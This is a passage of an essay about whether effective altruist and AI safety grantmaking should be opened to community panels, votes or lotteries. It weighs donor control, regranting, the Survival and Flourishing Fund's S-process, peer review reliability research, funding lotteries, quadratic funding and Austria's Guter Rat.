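Alexander Berger, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, objected in Whitaker's thread that the usual moral arguments for democracy would favor giving control to a much broader public than "the self-selected EA community". He was more persuaded by the argument that having more decision-makers would improve decisions, but thought it supported regranting or forecasting tournaments more than voting.

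One commenter added that political theorists often justify democracy on the grounds that states coerce their members, which charitable foundations do not do. Someone replied that large donors influence much of the world even if they do not coerce it, a common complaint about billionaire philanthropy. The counterargument was that if influence alone entitled people to a vote, every powerful country would have to let foreigners vote, and the whole world would control EA's grants, which is again not what the reformers had asked for.

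A narrower principle is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Who that includes depends on the grant. Money for EA conferences and student groups mostly affects effective altruists, so they have a fairly strong claim to a say in how it is spent. One commenter who identified as an effective altruist saw no reason to have more say over bednets than the Kenyans who would sleep under them. AI safety grants are meant to reduce a danger to everyone, and longtermists would also count people not yet born. An assembly of effective altruists would include more people than a foundation does, but it would otherwise have no better claim to speak for everyone affected.

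Some readers argued that billionaires do not morally deserve their fortunes, and Moskovitz, who attributed most of his success to luck, said he felt no moral conviction about owning his. If that is right, the money may morally belong to the world's poorest people, but by the same reasoning it still does not belong to the movement.

In global health, funders have tried to consult more widely. A commenter noted that the World Health Organization increasingly stresses fair procedures for setting priorities, alongside evidence on cost-effectiveness. Someone working in Uganda replied that consultation there tends to favor officials and well-paid charity staff, and leads to more meetings and training sessions with attendance allowances. Surveys avoid some of these problems. In 2019, GiveWell researched the moral priorities of people like those its charities serve, which gave these people some influence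 without an assembly.

Berger's objection defeats the claim that effective altruists have a special democratic right to the money. It is much weaker against Cremer and ConcernedEAs, who mainly argued that collective decisions would be better and less risky. One reader, though, defended giving the community a say as a compromise between leaving decisions to a few grantmakers and opening them to the whole world, since its members at least share the aim of doing the most good. The reader suggested that funders ask whether their plans would still work without an EA community. If not, the reader argued, the community had earned some say.

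### Complaints and the donor's last word

Donors can be answerable to other people without giving them a vote. Moskovitz suggested that Open Philanthropy could have an appeals board for claims about conflicts of interest or retaliation. Open Philanthropy might keep the formal power to decide, but would have strong reasons to follow the board's advice. Such a board would have helped with the fear Cremer reported in 2021, that people could lose their grants for criticism, because applicants could have complained to someone other than the grantmaker. Moskovitz added that the EA Forum already served this purpose and that Open Philanthropy was reasonably responsive to it. A forum is a poor substitute, though, because its users cannot examine confidential files. One reader who had worked for a funder said that even anonymous surveys missed the most useful criticism, because the details identified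 who was complaining.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in a field where funders and recipients know one another well. *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* criticized a $177,000 grant in July 2021 from the Long-Term Future Fund to the Centre for the Governance of AI, because both belonged to Effective Ventures. The charity was in effect paying itself with outside donors' money. Later the chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister fund for EA infrastructure stepped down because both also worked at Open Philanthropy, according to Longterm Wiki. The change was meant to make EA Funds more independent, but EA Funds still depended on Open Philanthropy financially. Open Philanthropy had been paying its entire operating budget and now offered each of the two funds up to $3.5 million, at two dollars for every dollar from other donors.

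Good Ventures has the last word on its grants, and in 2024 it announced that it would leave a handful of small areas, worth less than 5% of its yearly grants, because its leaders were stretched too thin. Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and Good Ventures said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger gave research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration as an example of work that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. He called the reliance on one funder a structural risk.

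Moskovitz spent hours answering critics there. He believed the abandoned areas were probably valuable, but said each took energy and attention as well as money, and that he could not separate himself from what his grantees did. He preferred to forgo some potential value. Habryka told him the decision had made Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees more cautious, and Moskovitz accepted that it had a chilling effect, which he had not intended.

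"I do want agency over our grants," Moskovitz wrote. He no longer wanted to discover that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He also said that he had no controlling vote on Open Philanthropy's board and would happily leave it, and that his power came from the lack of other donors. Leaving would have changed little as long as he could refuse to pay. Good Ventures again made the decision in October 2025, when it became open to funding work on digital minds again and a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work.

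By early 2025 Moskovitz had lost patience with the idea that Open Philanthropy should answer to the community. He wrote that it was just as hard to hold the community accountable. He could withdraw money after the fact, but he could not have stopped Bankman-Fried from going on podcasts, and he still shared the blame for what people associated with EA did. He then said he no longer planned to take part in the forum, which two years earlier he had described as the place where people could appeal.

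### Delegating without giving up the veto

Regranting spreads the work of choosing grants without an electorate, but at the FTX Future Fund five people kept final approval. One regranter without a budget of their own reported that the fund accepted 11 of their 21 recommendations, accounting for 32% of the money they had requested. An applicant to another regranter had the impression that the regranter was mostly guessing what the fund would approve. A veto can therefore influence what regranters recommend even when the donor rarely uses it.

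In the S-process, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, recommenders each estimate how valuable further dollars to each applicant would be at different funding levels, since the first $50,000 usually matters more than the tenth $50,000. They discuss the applications and revise their estimates. Software then simulates how each recommender would spend a share of the donors' money, taking into account what the others have already given.

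Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each. All three rank project X first, but it needs only $60,000, so each gives it $20,000. Two then prefer Y and give it their remaining $160,000, while the third gives $80,000 to Z. Under majority rule, Z would have received nothing. The S-process lets one well-informed enthusiast fund a project that colleagues do not understand, which is useful in a young field like AI safety, but it also allows one recommender's mistake to be funded.

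The donors decide how far to trust each recommender and can adjust the final grants or refuse to pay, as they did in October 2026. Even so, Moskovitz's decision to give through SFF this year was a change. Habryka had complained in 2024 that Open Philanthropy staff and people close to them discouraged him from working on SFF, and that Open Philanthropy's grantmakers seemed to consider the work a waste of time. Moskovitz replied that he wanted more diverse funding too, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time and energy.

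Another suggestion in Whitaker's thread would have reached more people. EA organizations could give their employees part of their compensation as money to donate. In one example, an employee with a $100,000 package takes home $80,000 and directs $20,000 to charities of her choice. After ten years she takes home $110,000 and directs $90,000. A donor who already trusts an organization enough to fund it would be trusting its staff with a little more, and nobody would need to define an effective altruist. But each employee would cost more, so organizations could hire fewer people.

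In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill argued for regranting and more large donors as part of a broader case for changing how EA was organized. He thought EA had "the worst of both worlds", because outsiders saw it as a single organization but it lacked the coordination of a real one. He wanted it to become more like an academic field such as philosophy, where journals and conferences provide services and nobody is in charge. A critic replied that philosophy would look very centralized if one association controlled 70% of its grants.

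MacAskill also saw a drawback to decentralization. When many people can act independently, the most optimistic of them may go ahead with a project that everyone else considers harmful. In AI safety, if ten donors judge a dangerous project separately, it could be funded even if only one of them misjudges it. He still leaned toward decentralization, mainly because he doubted that anyone could centralize the movement much further, and because he thought competition would help and the mistakes of a few early thinkers would be less likely to become entrenched.

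Smaller donors could have more influence than their budgets suggest, he noted, because Open Philanthropy limited its share of many organizations' funding. If the limit were half, an extra $100,000 from other people would let Open Philanthropy give the same organization another $100,000. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* reports that most of the newer donors connected with Anthropic would rather find a fund manager they trust than evaluate individual charities, and that some have found direct pitches stressful.

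## Would wider panels choose better grants, and at what cost in time?

Whitaker also expected a panel to choose worse grants. He wrote in *The EA community does not own its donors’ money* that Karnofsky, Berger and their staff made better funding decisions than almost any other effective altruist would, let alone a randomly chosen group. In his view, they understood the important questions more deeply than almost anyone, and many effective altruists had learned about those questions from Karnofsky's blog or Open Philanthropy's research. He considered insularity and conflicts of interest marginal problems by comparison.

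ConcernedEAs argued the opposite in *Doing EA Better*. They said decisions improve when more kinds of people contribute before the money goes out, because later criticism cannot prevent a mistake. They also thought EA confused seniority and shared values with expertise. As evidence, they cited citizens' assemblies, which they said had an excellent record from Ireland to Mongolia. But those assemblies dealt with major political decisions, which depend partly on the public's values. Values help less when a panel has to judge whether a new method for monitoring AI models will work.

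Neither side had a record of how often EA's grantmakers were right. One commenter under Whitaker's post wanted Open Philanthropy to let people bet against the success of particular grants, which would bring in outside knowledge without a vote. Another strongly doubted that betting would help. A bet needs an agreed test of success, and many AI safety grants don't have one.

### Fifteen judges or one expert

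The mathematical case for large groups goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose several judges choose between two options, one of them correct. Each judge has the same chance of being right, and their errors are independent. As the group grows, a majority vote becomes more accurate if that chance is above 50% and less accurate if it is below 50%.

| Who decides | Chance that each is right | Chance that the decision is right |
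|---|---|---|
| One expert | 70% | 70% |
| Three independent experts | 70% | 78% |
| Fifteen independent panelists | 60% | 79% |
| Fifteen panelists who all follow one source on half the proposals | 60% | 69% |
| Fifteen independent panelists | 45% | 35% |

Fifteen moderately good judges choose better grants than one expert, as the proposals' supporters would hope. But three experts do almost as well as the fifteen judges, so a funder could get most of the improvement by asking two more experts.

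In the fourth row, the judges share errors. On half the proposals, all fifteen panelists repeat the view of the same blog post, which is right 60% of the time, so the panel is right no more often than one panelist would be. On the other half, they judge independently. Overall, the panel does slightly worse than the single expert. Whitaker's remark about where effective altruists get their views therefore counts against the panel in a second way, because panelists who learned the subject from the grantmakers would tend to repeat the grantmakers' mistakes. Shared social circles have a similar effect, since people who discuss the same applicants at the same conferences do not form their opinions independently.

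These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI safety. The last row could apply to highly technical proposals if weak proposals often sound convincing to people outside the specialty. In that case, adding panelists would make the decision worse.

Independence between funders matters too. One reader of Whitaker's post expected democratic institutions to have worse flaws than the existing ones but still wanted to try them alongside, because they might fund important work that the others missed. Another replied that this depended on the other funders' blind spots. A community panel with the same blind spots as Open Philanthropy would add little, even if it were more democratic.

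### How far do expert reviewers agree?

Public research funders have far more data on group decisions than EA does. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It measures reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than from the reviewers or chance. Reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of the few reviews that each application usually received. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, these funders would need roughly 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

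The best statistical argument for larger panels is that much of what looks like one reviewer's judgment is noise, which averaging scores across reviewers removes, though any errors the reviewers share remain.

Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that reviewers picked for their knowledge of the subject would agree more, but found that these reviewers disagreed more, by about 15% of the average disagreement. This does not make them worse judges, because specialists may notice different strengths and faults. But a funder who relies on one specialist is taking a bigger risk than they might expect from the specialist's credentials.

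In a smaller experiment, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among reviewers in either the scores or the written critiques, and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

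But all 25 applications had already won funding. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) showed in *When zero may not be zero* that reliability is often zero when reviewers see only the best proposals, because those differ so little in quality. When they analyzed the full range of 2,076 applications to the NIH and 72 to a biological sciences program, reliability was above 0.6. The two results are compatible if reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones but cannot rank the good ones.

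Other data fit that reading. According to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether a weaker application deserved funding, but only 33–35% of the time on the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often than pairs with less. A panel might therefore be able to screen out poor AI safety proposals without the field's leading specialists. However, even the less expert reviewers in this study were scientific peers of the applicants, and a random sample of effective altruists would not be.

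Cremer wanted every panel to deliberate before it voted. Discussion increases agreement within a panel, but it may not make the panel's judgments more accurate. Carnes and Pier (2017) reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterwards, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them. Each panel had reached its own consensus, so a funder who convened only one would not see how arbitrary that consensus was.

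### Crowds and lone enthusiasts

Ethan Mollick and Ramana Nanda tested amateurs against experts more directly. In *Wisdom or Madness?*, they asked a panel of national experts to judge theater projects from the largest crowdfunding site, then compared the experts' choices with the crowd's. The two groups agreed to a significant degree. When they differed, the crowd was far more likely to back a project the experts would have turned down than the reverse. Projects that only the crowd liked did no worse, on any measure Mollick and Nanda used, than those both groups had chosen.

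This suggests that experts reject some good projects that a wider group would fund. But the theater crowd had the advantages of spending its own money and including many potential ticket buyers, whose enthusiasm helps a play succeed. AI safety projects have no such customers, and their intended beneficiaries, who include everyone alive, cannot easily tell whether a project has helped them. A crowd that approves more projects is also riskier in a field where some projects could do harm.

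Funders have tried a different way of rescuing rejected work, the golden ticket, which lets one reviewer approve a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang compared several ways the conference could have chosen 10% more papers to accept each year, judging each by how often other researchers later cited the chosen papers.

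Choosing the papers with the next-highest average scores worked best. They ended up 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than the golden-ticket papers, which had one unusually keen reviewer and did about as well as a random draw. This is some evidence for pooling judgments, from a field close to AI safety, and it raises a doubt about SFF's S-process, which also gives lone enthusiasts a say. But S-process recommenders have a limited budget, so backing one project leaves less for others, whereas Wang inferred enthusiasm from ordinary scores that reviewers could hand out freely. Citations are also a poor measure of safety, since a paper that helped companies build more capable AI could be cited thousands of times.

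Earlier research that Wang reviews gives less support to panels. Across 6,873 grants from one US health institute, panels' rankings were barely better than chance at distinguishing grants that later produced a highly cited paper from those that did not. This test, like Pier's, covered only funded work. At the US energy agency ARPA-E, program directors choose projects themselves, much as Coefficient Giving's staff do. They tended to pick proposals that divided the reviewers, with no significant loss in short-term performance. Neither result shows that an individual grantmaker chooses better than a panel, but together they give reason to doubt that panels choose better.

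### What happens when funders draw lots

If reviewers cannot rank the best proposals, a funder might as well choose among them by lottery, as ConcernedEAs suggested for some of EA's money. From 2013 to 2021, the Volkswagen Foundation had experts screen proposals, then chose some winners by jury and others by lottery. DORA (2025), an initiative to reform how institutions assess research, reports that the two groups had very similar publications, patents and later careers. So the jury's choices apparently added little measurable benefit. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* adds that the scheme increased the share of women and early-career researchers among the winners.

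The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, now uses a similar method for its small grants. Its fellows check that each application is good enough, and a lottery decides among those that pass. According to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), after the switch to the lottery the share of applicants who were not white rose from 25% to 35%, and their share of the winners rose from 19% to 34%, nearly in proportion to their share of applicants.

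A German foundation has held a lottery before peer review. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, studied its Freiraum program, which had €50 million for new ideas in university teaching. In 2024 applicants submitted 6,033 outlines of up to 1,500 characters, of which 5,792 were eligible. The foundation drew 500 of these at random, invited full proposals from those applicants only, and funded 152 after peer review. An eligible applicant had about a 1 in 38 chance of being funded.

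The main benefit was less wasted work. Applicants and their collaborators spent about 72 hours on a full proposal and 11 on an outline. Luebber and colleagues estimated that the whole process cost €4.2 million in people's time, 68% less than if applicants had gone straight to full proposals. The 68% figure relies on what applicants said they would have done. Women's share of the winners rose from 38% in 2022 to 47% in 2024, but the 2022 round was first come, first served, so this is not a comparison with ordinary peer review. Applicants split almost evenly over which system they preferred, and only about a quarter expected the lottery to fund better projects. The study did not follow the projects to check whether those expectations were right.

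*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that when every proposal above a threshold has the same chance of funding, a clearly stronger one can lose to a weaker one. If ten proposals pass and there is money for three, even the best has a 70% chance of getting nothing. This matters little if the ten are nearly equal, but in AI safety the loss could be large if, as many effective altruists believe, a few projects account for most of a field's results. Screening of AI safety proposals would also have to catch harmful projects, which are rarely a concern with a £10,000 history grant.

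### Votes on real money

Members of the EA community have voted on how to distribute small sums. The EA Forum held its first Donation Election in late 2023 to distribute a few tens of thousands of dollars. Anyone who had opened a forum account before a cutoff date could divide points among the candidate charities. The organizers eliminated the weakest candidates one by one until three remained, and these shared the money: the research group Rethink Priorities, a fund for newly founded charities, and EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund. None of the three works mainly on AI safety. The cutoff date was an easy way to guard against people joining just to vote, but the fund was too small to tempt many of them.

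Manifund's EA Community Choice round, in August 2024, was worth $200,000. Participants received between $100 and $800 each, depending on their involvement in EA, to give to projects that had helped them. Their gifts then determined how Manifund would divide $100,000 in matching money through quadratic funding, a rule that rewards the number of a project's donors more than the size of their gifts. To find a project's match, the funder adds up the square roots of its gifts, squares the total, and subtracts the gifts themselves:

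match = (√*g*₁ + √*g*₂ + … + √*g*ₙ)² − (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ)

The three projects below each raise $100.

| Gifts | Match before scaling | Share of a $5,100 pot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gifts of $1 | 100² − 100 = $9,900 | $4,950 |
| 4 gifts of $25 | 20² − 100 = $300 | $150 |
| 1 gift of $100 | 10² − 100 = $0 | $0 |

The matches add up to $10,200, so with only $5,100 available the funder halves them all. The rule counts a hundred separate donors as a sign of broad support, but one donor with a hundred accounts can imitate them, and so turn a gift that would get no match into one that gets most of the matching money. Fake participants would have been even more useful to a cheat in Manifund's round, because each would have come with a budget as well as a larger match. Quadratic funding therefore still requires the funder to define an electorate, and makes the list of voters more important.

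People in the Manifund round judged which projects had helped them, which they knew firsthand. That makes this kind of round a reasonable way to reward student groups, events and newsletters after the fact. It would be much less informative about a research proposal that only a few specialists can assess.

A much larger test took place in Austria, outside EA. Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress to a chemical and pharmaceutical fortune, gave away €25 million and let strangers choose the recipients. Her project, *Guter Rat* ("good counsel"), invited 10,000 randomly chosen residents in January 2024. From those who replied, the organizers selected 50 people whose ages, incomes and backgrounds resembled the population's. They met over six weekends, heard from experts and were paid for their time. Engelhorn had no veto, though the money would have gone back to her if the group had failed to reach a widely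 supported decision. In June the group announced grants of €40,000 to €1.6 million to 77 organizations.

*Guter Rat* shows that a rich donor can hand over a large sum and that a randomly selected panel can finish allocating it. It drew its panel from a whole country, so it never had to decide who counted as a member, the question that had stopped Moskovitz. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the grants, because the panel chose mostly among social and environmental causes that its members could understand, and nobody chose a second set of grants with the same budget for comparison.

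The Volkswagen Foundation has come closer to a proper comparison. In 2024 it let applicants to one program review each other's proposals while a traditional panel judged the same ones, and promised to fund both groups' choices, according to *Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation*. In AI safety, the big 2026 rounds at SFF and Lightcone Commons have relied on selected judges rather than on applicants reviewing each other.

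### How long would applicants wait?

Speed matters more in AI safety than in most research because the systems under study change within months and many applicants are individuals without a salary to fall back on. EA Funds' staff knew of valuable projects that never happened because funders could not pay in time, and they admitted that their own decisions took longer than they wanted. But in a discussion of the Long-Term Future Fund's delays, an experienced fundraiser guessed that a funder replying within two months was faster than about 80% of institutional funders, and estimated that traditional nonprofit funders usually take three to six months.

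Coefficient Giving's three-month promise is at the fast end of that range. Conventional research funders are slower. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025) sets a closing date of 5 November 2025 and a deadline of 15 April 2026 for results. That is a little over five months for grants of at most £10,000, in a scheme that already uses a lottery. The Freiraum program's lottery saved applicants a lot of work, but the process still took seven and a half months in 2024, from outlines in February to decisions in October.

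A standing panel would add much less delay than one convened for each grant. If it met once a month, the average applicant would wait about two weeks for the next meeting, plus the time members need to read the proposals. A funder could keep the total wait within three months and let staff approve urgent requests between meetings. With a new panel, the organizers would first have to draw names, wait for replies, check for conflicts of interest and explain the subject. *Guter Rat* took about five months from its invitations to its results, which is reasonable for dividing €25 million among 77 organizations but far too long for deciding on one researcher's $50,000 stipend.

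A panel that reviews past grants, as in Cremer's proposed accountability layer, need not delay anyone, but it would take up the panelists' time. Freiraum's reviewers spent an average of 1.9 hours on each proposal. At that rate, fifteen people who each read 40 past grants would need about 1,140 hours in total, or roughly two working weeks per person. Finding out what each project achieved would take longer. The review could make future bad grants less likely, but it could not stop those already made. For research meant to prevent a catastrophe years from now, the panel would often have to judge the grantmaker's reasoning before anyone knew the result.
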